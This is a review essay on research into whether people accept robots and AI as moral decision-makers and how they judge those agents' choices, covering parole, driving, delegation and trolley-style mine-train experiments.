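# Judging the machine and judging its choice: whether people accept artificial agents as moral decision-makers, and how they evaluate the decisions those agents make

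## What is the difference between judging a decision-maker and judging a decision?

An artificial agent is a robot or AI system that makes, or helps make, decisions that matter morally to people. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024), a review of the experimental research, describes kidney exchanges, where an algorithm matches living donors with patients and so determines who gets a kidney and who stays on the waiting list. It also discusses self-driving cars, which can shift risk between people by where they drive in a lane. A car that keeps slightly to the left increases the risk to a cyclist on its left and reduces the risk to a truck driver on its right.

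Since the mid-2010s, psychologists and some economists have run experiments on how ordinary people react when a machine makes a moral decision. People can judge both the machine and its decision. An *eligibility judgment* is about whether an agent should be making a certain kind of moral decision at all. A *decision judgment* is about a particular decision, for example that it was right, wrong, permissible, fair or blameworthy.

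*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether people consider artificial agents eligible to make moral decisions from how people evaluate the decisions those agents make. Its experiments address the second question. Not every researcher separates the two so clearly, and the same word sometimes refers to both.

### The same prisoners, released twice

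Bigman and Gray studied parole decisions in one experiment in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Some participants read about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. The others read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decision-making. Both groups then read that a parole decision depends on the prisoner's remorse, criminal history, efforts at rehabilitation and likelihood of committing further crimes, and on the victims' emotional testimony. Finally, each group rated the committee or CompNet, whichever it had read about, as a maker of parole decisions.

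Bigman and Gray did not tell participants about any particular release, but suppose the committee and CompNet review the same twenty files, release the same six prisoners and give the same written reasons. For one man, the reasons are that he has admitted the robbery, finished a training course and has no record of violence.

The committee and CompNet chose the same six releases, so someone who thinks the releases were right has to think so in both cases. But agreeing with the list doesn't settle who should decide, and the same person can consistently want the committee to continue and CompNet to stop. Eligibility covers future cases, and a person may trust the committee but not the computer with an unusual case. It may also matter who answers to a victim's family when a release goes badly, or whether a prisoner is owed a hearing before somebody who knows what remorse feels like.

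One can object that the two decisions are not the same. A committee member who writes "he shows remorse" may be drawing on an understanding that a computer lacks, and if the way a decider reaches a decision is part of the decision, CompNet has made a different one. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by adopting a workable convention. They hold the choice and its outcome constant, and attribute any remaining difference in the ratings to the change of decider.

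Since a person can accept or reject the decider, and approve or disapprove of the decision, there are four combinations. All of them have human parallels:

- **Decider accepted, decision approved.** A judge with no stake in the case convicts a thief on good evidence.
- **Decider accepted, decision disapproved.** A properly chosen jury acquits a man whom nearly everyone who followed the trial thinks guilty. People attack the verdict and go on wanting juries.
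- **Decider rejected, decision approved.** A judge who owns shares in a company hears a lawsuit against it and gives a fair verdict, the same one that any other judge would have given. An observer can agree with every line of it and still hold that this judge had no business hearing the case.
- **Decider rejected, decision disapproved.** An official takes a bribe and gives the contract to the briber, whose bridge is unsafe.

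Having two concepts is useful because people do not always end up in the first or last of these. *Dissociation* is the finding that the two judgments vary separately, so that one cannot predict the second from the first.

Judgments of a decision-maker and of its decisions could be linked in at least two ways. People might reject machines because they expect them to decide badly, so that their judgment of the machine is a prediction of how they would judge its decisions. Bigman and Gray saw this problem in their first experiments, where participants rated the decider without hearing of any decision, and in later experiments they specified how the decision turned out. People might also think less of a decision because of who made it. Sundvall and colleagues mention that people may judge robots' decisions differently from humans' because they already regard robots as inappropriate deciders.

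### Whether machines really are moral agents

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be a moral agent, meaning something that acts for reasons and can properly bear responsibility. Judging a decision-maker or its decision doesn't depend on the answer. People sometimes let a lottery decide who gets a scarce school place without thinking the lottery is a moral agent. An official who takes bribes is a moral agent but is unfit to award contracts. Bonnefon and colleagues call machines "moral agents" throughout their review, but only to organise the findings, and they state that they have nothing to contribute to the philosophical debate.

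Experiments can measure how much of a mind people *perceive* in a machine. Psychologists usually split this into two dimensions. Perceived *agency* is how well people think an entity can reason, plan and act on its intentions, and perceived *experience* is how much they think it can feel. In the parole experiment, Bigman and Gray had participants rate CompNet or the committee on twelve capacities, each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The six agency capacities were communicating with others, thinking, planning, intelligence, foresight and the ability to think things through. The six experience capacities were sensitivity to pain, happiness, fear, compassion, empathy and guilt. Machines tend to score near the middle of the scale for agency and near the bottom for experience, which is why explanations of why people might not want machines to decide refer to both dimensions.

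These are matters of degree. A high agency score measures how the rater sees the machine, not whether the machine thinks.

### Measuring eligibility

The most useful measure of eligibility for present purposes is a short scale by Bigman and Gray. Participants mark how far they agree, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with three statements about the agent:

- it is appropriate for the agent to make these decisions;
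- the agent should be the one to make them;
- the agent "should be forbidden from making these decisions".

Agreement with the third statement counts against the agent. Answers to the three statements were closely related. In the parole experiment, Cronbach's alpha was 0.93; this statistic approaches 1 when the items of a scale all seem to measure the same thing.

Bigman and Gray call their score "permissibility", which can mislead because the word usually describes an act in moral psychology, whereas in their experiments it describes the agent in the role of decider. A low rating might still contain some disapproval of the act, since in some of their stories participants had just read that the agent chose a risky operation and that the patient died. The comparison with a human deals with most of this worry, because the human in the story makes the same choice with the same result. Bigman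 and Gray accordingly define aversion to machine decisions as finding moral decisions by machines less acceptable than those by adult humans, so a low score for a machine would be little evidence of aversion if a human doctor scored just as low.

Bigman and Gray also tried another method, which was to have participants choose who should decide. With either method, an eligibility judgment depends on the role. A person can accept a machine as an adviser but refuse it the final say, and might also accept it in a *moral compliance role*, where the agent only enforces moral rules that others have already settled.

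Eligibility judgments resemble *algorithm aversion*, a preference for a human over an algorithm even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Much of the research on algorithm aversion is not about morality, and the preference varies with the task. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, summarise earlier findings that people tend to prefer human judgment in medicine and an algorithm's judgment in numerical tasks. People may therefore reject a machine for a moral decision partly because of a more general reluctance to let machines decide. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people may be averse to machines making decisions in many domains.

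### Measuring the judgment of a decision

Many experiments on decision judgments use a *sacrificial dilemma*, a case where harming one person would save several. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Pulling the lever is the *utilitarian choice*, which saves the most people or produces the best total outcome. Not pulling it is the *deontological choice*, which respects a rule such as "do not kill", whatever the outcome.

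These labels describe options, and Sundvall and colleagues point out that a participant can prefer the utilitarian option without being a utilitarian. They also repeat a common criticism of the trolley problem, that the utilitarian choice is to act and the deontological choice is to do nothing. Someone who picks the deontological option may care about a moral rule or may just dislike interfering.

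After reading the story, participants rate the decision, but researchers word the rating in quite different ways. Sundvall and colleagues began with a five-item scale of "moral approval". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the decision was morally acceptable, morally wrong, unethical, irresponsible, and something that people should not consider morally right. All five items are about the decision, not about whether a robot should have been the one to make it. Other researchers ask a single yes-or-no question, or ask participants what the agent should do before it acts.

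These measures don't all agree. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem set in a mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will crash unless somebody switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants judged both whether redirecting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. The counts below combine all versions of the story, with human and robot agents.

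| | Impermissible | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Should not redirect | 244 | 43 |
| Should redirect | 89 | 626 |

About 13% of the participants therefore answered the two questions differently. The 43 in the top right are easy to understand, since many things are permissible but better avoided. The 89 are more puzzling, because they thought that the agent should do something impermissible. They may have seen the killing as a wrong that somebody has to commit anyway, or taken "should" as a question about the best outcome and "permissible" as a question about rules.

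Blame is directed at an agent, but it is still a judgment of a decision because it concerns a particular act. One can blame a judge for a careless sentence without thinking that someone else should have heard the case. People can also blame an agent for an act they consider permissible. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, found that people generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, yet blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. A researcher who collected only one of these ratings would misunderstand what people think about the sacrifice.

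Part of the explanation may be that the ratings draw on different information. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people give different weight to an agent's mental states when judging wrongness, blame and punishment. This could matter a good deal for machines, because people are unsure about machines' mental states. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people readily blame machines, even though blame means nothing to a machine.

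Fairness ratings concern how a decision treats one person or group compared with another. A parole decision can be permissible on its own but unfair if an identical file led to a different decision. People's standards of fairness also vary by context. In the research that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people wanted university admission algorithms to admit all demographic groups at similar rates. For bail, they wanted groups to have equal rates of false positives, in which a defendant is wrongly classed as a risk.

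When people rate a human higher than a machine, the meaning of the result therefore depends on whether they were rating the decision-maker or the decision. The same distinction applies to what Chen and Xie call a *value fork*, a case where people hold that a machine ought to act differently from a human in the same situation. They are concerned with what each agent may or should do. A person could think that a robot ought to divert the train and a human ought not to, and also that no robot should ever control the switch.

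### Who sees what

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one condition, as in the parole experiment, where nobody rated both CompNet and the committee. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant sees several conditions and can compare them. Some experiments mix the two. In the later experiments of Sundvall and colleagues, a lifeguard can save only some of the people in the water. Each participant read about either a human or a humanoid robot lifeguard but rated both of the possible rescues.

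Both designs have drawbacks. Participants who see only one condition can't adjust their answers to look even-handed between humans and machines, but when they give a computer 3 out of 5, they may mean "good, for a computer". Side-by-side comparison reduces that problem but lets participants guess what the experiment is about.

To establish a dissociation in individual people, researchers would ideally collect both judgments from the same participants about the same case, but many experiments collect only one. This affects how much weight to give Garcia and colleagues, who suggest a "potential dissociation" between people's willingness to attribute moral agency to AI and their evaluation of AI's moral judgments. They ran a *source-blind test*, in which participants rate moral judgments without being told whether a human or a machine wrote them. Their 230 participants guessed the source of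 each answer and indicated whether they agreed with the judgment and with the reasons for it. In the most emotionally charged dilemmas, they agreed more with the machine's answers, though they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written.

That evidence concerns how people evaluate moral judgments. For the claim that people reject AI as a moral agent, Garcia and colleagues rely on Bigman and Gray, who used different participants and scenarios. Bigman and Gray also measured whether people think a machine should decide, which is not quite the same as whether they see it as a moral agent, so the word "potential" is appropriate.

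## Are people willing to let machines make moral decisions?

The experiments most often cited to show that people are unwilling to let machines make moral decisions asked participants to rate a decision-maker before it had decided anything. Because participants had no particular choice to like or dislike, their ratings come close to measuring only whether they think the decision-maker should be making moral decisions at all.

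For their first experiment, on driving, Bigman and Gray recruited 242 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, which can affect people in the car, pedestrians and people in other cars. Some participants, chosen at random, then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the rest read that an autonomous computer program would. The second experiment, with 241 people, compared CompNet with the state committee as makers of parole decisions. Both experiments used the three-statement permissibility scale, which runs from 1 to 5 with 3 as its neutral midpoint.

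| Decision | Human decider | Machine decider | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so these are very large. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random participant who rated the human would give a higher score than a random participant who rated the machine about 87% of the time. (The driving experiment has a small reporting error. Bigman and Gray state that they excluded 23 of the 242 participants, but their test statistic implies that about 240 remained. A gap this size would survive either way.)

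The two effects are almost equal but reflect different attitudes. People were lukewarm about the driving program, which scored just under the midpoint, and most of the gap comes from how readily they accepted a human driver. People rejected CompNet, which scored 1.80, but they gave the parole committee only mild approval, which suggests that they have doubts about parole decisions whoever makes them.

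Participants were also not told how safely the program drove or how well CompNet predicted reoffending, so some may have marked the machines down because they expected bad decisions. Bigman and Gray's later experiments address this by specifying the outcome. The parole comparison was also uneven, because it set a panel that included experts against a general-purpose supercomputer. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, criticise some research on algorithm aversion for giving participants unequal information about the two deciders in a way that favours the human. The parole experiment seems more open to that criticism than the driving experiment, which described both deciders in a single bare sentence.

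In another study, however, Bigman and Gray found that people often chose a machine over a human in a medical story. They considered the results "somewhat ambiguous" and put the study in the supplementary materials, partly so that it would not go unpublished.

### Choosing between a human and a computer

The preference for humans varies when researchers ask about a wider range of decisions. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) wrote 18 scenarios in which AI already made decisions or was likely to do so, including criminal sentencing. For each scenario, participants completed one sentence about who *should* make such decisions, which is a judgment of eligibility, and another about who would probably make the *best* ones, which is a prediction of quality. The answers ran from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans".

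In three surveys of about a hundred people each, Kramer and colleagues found that participants leaned towards computers for some tasks, such as choosing a vehicle's following distance or deciding which advertisements consumers see. For kidney exchanges, their answers were near the midpoint of the scale. No trait such as personality or age consistently predicted the answers, although the researchers had expected these to matter. Whether a human could override the computer also made no difference, which is surprising because people often propose human oversight as a remedy.

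People who believed that computers are good at complicated tasks were more likely to prefer them as decision-makers. So were people who had heard of or experienced computers making the kind of decision in question. The second survey found this link with familiarity in 16 of the 18 scenarios, but the third found it in only 7 of 18, so the link is real but inconsistent.

Familiarity might cause acceptance, or people who like computers might notice them more. To find out, Kramer and colleagues asked 177 people for their preferences, gave them a short article about kidney exchanges, and asked again. Depending on the version, the article added that computers already make the decision in some exchanges, that computers are believed to achieve higher success rates, both, or neither. Preferences for the kidney exchange moved towards computers by about half a point on a five-point scale. Even the version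 that only mentioned that a computer could do the job had an effect. No group answered twice without reading an article, so part of the shift may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. However, preferences in most of the other scenarios barely changed, which counts against a general drift.

In a further experiment, participants who imagined hearing that computers were already coordinating kidney exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. Others imagined the same thing but also read that there was not yet enough data to tell whether computers did better than humans, and they moved 0.29 points towards humans. People apparently take a machine's use as a sign that it works, and become wary when told that data on its performance are lacking. Most participants had never thought about this subject, so one should not expect views on sentencing to shift as easily.

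The largest survey to challenge the idea that people are generally averse to machine decision-makers is *Worse Than Human?*, by the law professors Bambauer and Risch. They asked over four thousand Americans to imagine a decision about themselves: whether they would get a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or have to pay a traffic fine. The survey assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as the initial decider, described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and let the respondent switch.

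*When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch's summary for Brookings, reports that respondents chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time and that their choice depended heavily on what each option offered. When the algorithm cost less or paid more, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when it had no such advantage. When one decider had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate one. People also tended to keep the decider the software first assigned them. Of those who started with an algorithm, 62% kept it, and of those who started with a human, 58% stayed with the human.

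The 52.2% figure averages over conditions that the researchers designed, in some of which the algorithm was cheaper, faster or more accurate, so a different mix of conditions would have produced a different number. Aversion is better measured by the cases where neither option had an advantage. When the accuracy of both was unknown in such cases, 65% chose the human. Bambauer and Risch report similar shares when both deciders had a low error rate (60%) or a high one (64%). These data show a mild preference for humans, which a modest practical benefit is enough to overturn.

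Schaap and Bosse reached a similar conclusion from three experiments with 841 people. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm described side by side. Each offered a predicted return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave the participant the final say or did not. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely the expert") to 7 ("definitely the algorithm"). The overall average was 3.75, not reliably different from the neutral 4. The average was 6.20 when only the algorithm offered the higher return and 1.78 when only the expert did. Having the final say also affected people's choices, but far less. When the returns were equal, people slightly preferred the expert.

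A gap between 3% and 21% would outweigh most other considerations, so the experiment shows that people will give up a weak preference for a large advantage, not that they have no preference. Schaap and Bosse also ran a version in which participants had a real pound to invest and another about dating, and again found little sign of a default aversion.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people reject algorithms as such, but weaker evidence against Bigman and Gray on moral decisions. Investing one's own money or choosing one's own date is hardly a moral decision in the sense that parole is, and someone who accepts a worse decider for a lower price usually risks only their own interests. The clinical trial and the traffic fine come closer, since the trial allocates a scarce treatment and the fine is a punishment. Bambauer and Risch left out criminal sentencing on the grounds that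 society may not tolerate more errors there in exchange for lower costs.

They read their results as showing that people want a human more as the stakes rise. For the gift card, 56.4% chose the algorithm, while for the traffic fine, 56% chose the human. But 58.4% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, which matters far more to most people than the gift card. The fine also differs from the loan in that the decider has to find that somebody broke the law. Four scenarios are too few to tell whether the size of the stakes or the kind of judgment made the difference.

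### Handing over one's own decision

Ratings and hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so economists prefer experiments in which people can hand a decision to a machine, with money at stake for somebody else.

In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) let laboratory participants delegate a task whose results affected a third party, and impartial observers then evaluated the delegation. Participants hesitated to delegate to a machine, and observers rewarded people less for choosing a machine than for choosing a human. Gogoll and Uhl tested two likely explanations, that people thought the machine was less useful and that they trusted it less, but neither accounted for the results. They concluded that people object to machines in the moral domain as such. The evidence doesn't establish this, because many other explanations remain, including a worry about who will answer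 for a mistake.

The hesitation did not reappear in a later experiment by the same research group, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022). Participants made a delegation choice that affected another player's pay, and they showed no significant difference between delegating to a human and to an algorithm.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the reverse of the 2018 result. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they gave 800 participants, mostly students, a choice between two donations. The default was $5 for a mosquito net, which protects one child from malaria. The alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. One in ten decisions led to a payment. Instead of choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and the other half could delegate it to an AI they were told nothing about. Anyone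 who delegated would never find out which charity got the money.

Of those who could delegate to an AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In a second study with much larger samples, representative of Germany and the United States by age and gender, the rates were 27.8% for the AI and 18.32% for the person. This difference did not vary significantly between the two countries, or by age or gender.

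Hüholt and Szech also varied whether the donation was real. When it was imaginary, 25.92% delegated to the AI and 20.67% to the human. When it was real, 29.74% delegated to the AI and 15.93% to the human. If people become more willing to use a machine when a decision has real consequences, the many experiments that rely on hypothetical stories may underestimate their willingness.

The result compares demand for an AI delegate with demand for a human one, but most participants wanted neither. Even when they could delegate to the AI, 83% of the students and 72% of people in the representative samples made the decision themselves. The human delegate was also a stranger with no special knowledge, so people who prefer an AI to a stranger might still prefer a doctor or a parole board to an AI. And either choice would give money to a well-regarded charity to help children at risk, so participants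 who delegated could be confident that the outcome wouldn't be terrible.

Delegating a decision also does not necessarily show that a person considers the delegate fit to make it, because they may simply find the decision unpleasant. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, while only 4% gave that reason for delegating to a human. A wish to pass on responsibility was more common among those who chose a human (44%) than among those who chose the AI (19%). Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of the confidence in the AI is self-serving, because participants in the second study rated its ability more highly when they had a real decision that they could delegate to an AI (2.81 out of 5) than when the decision was hypothetical (2.63). This difference is small, and the low ratings are perhaps more telling. Even the group with the most reason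 to think well of the AI rated it below the midpoint of the scale, on items that included whether AI can make good moral decisions.

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found a related pattern in a dictator game, where one person divides money, here $10, between themselves and somebody else. Participants who assigned the AI more responsibility for the transfer were more likely to involve it. This correlation could run in either direction, since people who have used an AI have a motive to say afterwards that it was responsible.

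### Delegators, onlookers and people on the receiving end

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments may arise because they put people in different positions. Bigman and Gray's participants were onlookers, who had no decision to make and nothing to gain from a machine making it. The Karlsruhe participants had a burdensome decision that they could hand to a machine. People can want to use a machine themselves and still think that others should not. A manager, for example, might be glad to let software choose whom to lay off, but appalled to be laid off that way.

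An experiment about layoffs supports this. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, Freisinger and Schneider (2024) found that people making a fictional layoff decision on their own behalf were keener to delegate it to AI than people making it on behalf of others. People affected by the decision preferred a human to make it, at least when the decider was acting on their own behalf. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating to AI was relief from responsibility.

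Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because about half of Bambauer and Risch's respondents chose the algorithm even though they were on the receiving end of every decision. The difference may be that they chose for themselves. An applicant who picks an algorithm because it is cheaper has agreed to it, unlike an employee whose boss picks one. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

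Onlookers are not consistent either. Gogoll and Uhl's observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine, but Feier and colleagues found that when a delegated task went badly, others punished the delegator less if the delegate was a machine. An onlooker may disapprove of someone for using a machine but, once harm has been done, put some of the blame on the machine.

### Attitudes since conversational AI

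Bigman and Gray, Kramer and colleagues, and Gogoll and Uhl all published in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT made talking to an AI common. Their participants read about supercomputers and programs, and many had probably never used anything they would have called AI. Attitudes may well have changed since then.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They asked 589 Americans, representative by sex, age and political affiliation, how acceptable they found various uses of AI, from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). The list had 100 entries, and each participant rated a random twelve, so every average rests on roughly 70 people. Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. A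 selection:

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the launch of nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 64% |
| Determining criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 38% |
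| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Triaging emergency patients | 3.75 | 68% | 46% |

All seven uses fall below the neutral point of 4, but their ratings vary widely, and perceived risk alone does not explain the differences. Participants rated the driverless car as risky as AI control of nuclear weapons and slightly riskier than AI sentencing, yet they found it far more acceptable than either. Fewer thought it reduced accountability, and only 3% called it dishonest, compared with 39% for sentencing. Life-and-death triage in an emergency department was more acceptable than settling a small claim. The least acceptable civilian uses in the table are those where an official passes judgment on a person, which is consistent with the traffic fine result in Bambauer and Risch's survey. Eriksson and colleagues also cite Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who found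 that people were more favourable to AI in job programmes for welfare recipients and in refugee settlement than in parole decisions.

The wording may explain part of the ranking. The sentencing item specifies that no human reviews the result, whereas the triage item mentions only "using AI", which a reader could take to mean a tool that a nurse uses.

These ratings can be compared with those from 2018 if both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100. Bigman and Gray's driving program then scores 45 and CompNet 20, while in 2025 the driverless car scores about 40 and AI sentencing 14. The wording, samples and decisions all differ, so the small declines aren't meaningful, but the two pairs of scores are very similar. In both sets, people were lukewarm about machines that drive and opposed to machines that decide how long someone stays in prison. Bigman and Gray used "aversion" to mean the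 gap between humans and machines. Eriksson and colleagues did not ask about human deciders, so their data can't show whether that gap is still as large.

Eriksson and colleagues cite a September 2025 Pew Research Center report in which most Americans saw a role for AI in daily life but remained more concerned than excited about its spread. Most also wanted more control over how it is used.

People who reported more personal experience with AI found its uses more acceptable overall, as Kramer and colleagues also found. The correlation was a modest 0.22. Using AI may reassure people, or those who already approve of it may use it more. People have had little chance to become familiar with AI making the decisions they most want to keep from machines. Experience with AI sentencing, for example, averaged 1.27 on a five-point scale.

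## In sacrificial dilemmas, is a machine judged differently from a human who makes the same choice?

People may reject a machine as a decision-maker before it makes a decision, as Bigman and Gray's participants rejected the parole computer. To test whether people also think worse of a machine's choices, most researchers have used a sacrificial dilemma. The differences they have found are smaller than people's preference for a human decision-maker over a machine. These differences also depend on whether participants rate permissibility, wrongness or blame, and some have disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment.

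### The runaway mine train

Chen and Xie took their mine train story from Malle and colleagues (2015). Either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail-switching system when it becomes clear that a runaway train will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. On the side rail, the train would slow down but kill a miner who is working there in a headset that blocks the noise of a power tool.

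The two versions of the dilemma differ only in the words for the agent. Participants can rate whether an action is permissible before the agent decides. To judge wrongness and blame, they need to know what the agent did, so some read that it switched the train and others that it did not. Malle and Scheutz (2016) describe the procedure in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. Participants first chose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong" and explained their answer. They then rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible, and explained that rating too.

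In the 2015 results, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the repairman. Far fewer people called it morally wrong when the robot made it, according to the summary by Zhang, Wu and colleagues in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023). Participants judged the human more severely for diverting the train but the robot more severely for leaving it on course, as Laakasuo notes in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023).

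The repairman got more blame for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but accounts of the robot differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that it got almost as much blame for refraining as for acting, while Malle and Scheutz report that it got more for refraining. In both accounts, the robot did not get the extra blame that a human gets for sacrificing someone. Malle and Scheutz call this pattern the human-robot asymmetry.

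People who permit the sacrifice may still blame the repairman for the death on the side rail, because he caused it and would not have caused the other four. This doesn't explain why they don't apply the same reasoning to the robot.

### Repeating the blame result

Malle and Scheutz ran three further experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 633, 941 and 423 participants. Each participant read about one agent making one choice. The agent was a human, a robot or an "AI" without a robot's body, and most versions included a drawing. The third experiment replaced the switch with a chute, which the agent could open to drop a heavy cart in front of the train.

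The table shows how much more blame an agent received for the sacrifice than for doing nothing, in points on the slider. A negative number means more blame for doing nothing. Where there was a picture, the robot figures are for the mechanical-looking robot.

| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3, text only | +30.7 | 0 |
| 3, with a picture | +17.7 | −5.1 |

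In every experiment, people blamed the human more for acting than for not acting. For the robot, this difference varied a good deal, and in the second experiment, which had the most participants, it was close to the human's. Malle and Scheutz treat that experiment as a failure to replicate.

The third experiment gives weaker support than it appears to. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below .05. Malle and Scheutz report .031 for the text-only comparison, but their test statistic gives that value only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-sided value is about .06. For the comparison with pictures, they report .08.

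The asymmetry also depended on wording. In the first experiment, it appeared when the agent decided whether to "switch the train onto the side rail" but not when the agent decided whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", although both phrases describe the same act. If mentioning the victim is enough to remove the difference, people probably don't have a settled rule that allows robots but not humans to sacrifice people.

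The 2015 wrongness result replicated less well than the blame result, and none of the three experiments reproduced it reliably. Participants were reluctant to call anything in this story wrong. In the third experiment, 18% to 32% did so, depending on the agent and the choice, which leaves little room for differences to show.

In the first experiment, 35.5% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame when they explained their answers, for example because a robot has no moral capacities or because its programmers were responsible. Only 16.9% rejected them as targets of wrongness judgments. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the rates differ because wrongness is more a judgment of actions and blame more a judgment of agents. People who objected often set the blame slider to zero, so a robot's low average can partly reflect a belief that blaming robots makes no sense, rather than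 approval of what the robot did. When these people were left out, the asymmetry in the first experiment remained, but a general tendency to blame the mechanical robot less than the human disappeared.

Participants also rated how much they would trust and rely on the agent, how intelligent it was and how much its co-workers would like it. They rated the human above every machine, whatever the choice. They also rated agents who intervened above those who stood back, so they blamed the repairman who diverted the train more than the one who did not, but also trusted him more. An experiment that measured only blame would suggest that people thought less of him.

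### Mechanical, humanoid and creepy robots

The words "advanced repair robot" could bring many different robots to mind, so Malle and Scheutz gave some participants a drawing of a mechanical-looking robot and others a drawing of a humanoid one, with identical text. In the first experiment, people blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing. They also blamed the human more for acting. The third experiment showed a similar pattern.

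The evidence is thin for the usual summary that the asymmetry holds for mechanical robots but not for humanoid ones. In the first experiment, judgments of the mechanical robot differed reliably from judgments of the human and those of the humanoid robot did not, but the direct comparison between the two robots had a *p*-value of .11. Each version of the story had only about twenty participants. If people relax human standards for things that look less human, they should have relaxed them most for the bodiless AI, yet they blamed it in much the same way as the human. Malle and Scheutz had no ready explanation, though they suspect that people without a clear picture of an "AI" fall back on what would be right or wrong in general.

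In Malle and Scheutz's work, a robot's resemblance to a human led people to treat it like one. Laakasuo and colleagues found a different effect in 2021. Their experiments used photographs of faces and drew on the *uncanny valley*, the finding that people feel uneasy about robots that look almost but not quite human. Participants considered decisions by such robots less moral than the same decisions by other agents, whether the choice was utilitarian or deontological.

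In the 2023 follow-up, Laakasuo showed 624 people a full-length photograph of a human or one of four robots. Participants rated how moral the agent's decisions were, from 1 to 7, in a series of dilemmas. The dilemmas were harsher than the mine train one, and in most of them the agent harms the victim directly. Participants rated a utilitarian choice roughly a third of a point less moral when one of the two creepiest robots made it than when the human did. They rated deontological choices most moral when the creepy robots made them. Neither effect was large, and the choice itself affected the ratings far more than who made it.

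Of the two robots that did badly, one was a very lifelike android and the other looked mechanical, so "human-looking" is also not quite the right description. People found both creepy. When Laakasuo adjusted statistically for creepiness, appearance no longer had a reliable effect on judgments of utilitarian choices, but it still affected judgments of deontological ones. In a second experiment, 221 visitors to a Finnish public library saw computer-generated faces that ranged from human to robot, and appearance made no difference to their judgments.

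Laakasuo suggests several reasons why the results conflict with Malle and Scheutz's. Malle and Scheutz measured blame and used drawings and a dilemma involving a switch, whereas Laakasuo measured the morality of the decision and used photographs and more violent dilemmas. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026), which covers 36 studies, lists appearance among the features that can lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. It seems safe to conclude that appearance can matter, but not to predict which robot people will judge more harshly.

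### Other countries and other dilemmas

Most of the mine train research used American participants. Komatsu and colleagues (2021) gave similar dilemmas to people in Japan and the United States and found parallel patterns of blame in both. According to Laakasuo, the Japanese participants evaluated a robot that did nothing more negatively than a human who did nothing. Zhang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people apply the same norms to robots and humans, because neither the agent nor the choice affected judgments of wrongness. The two summaries are compatible if the difference Laakasuo describes is in blame, which would fit the 2016 results.

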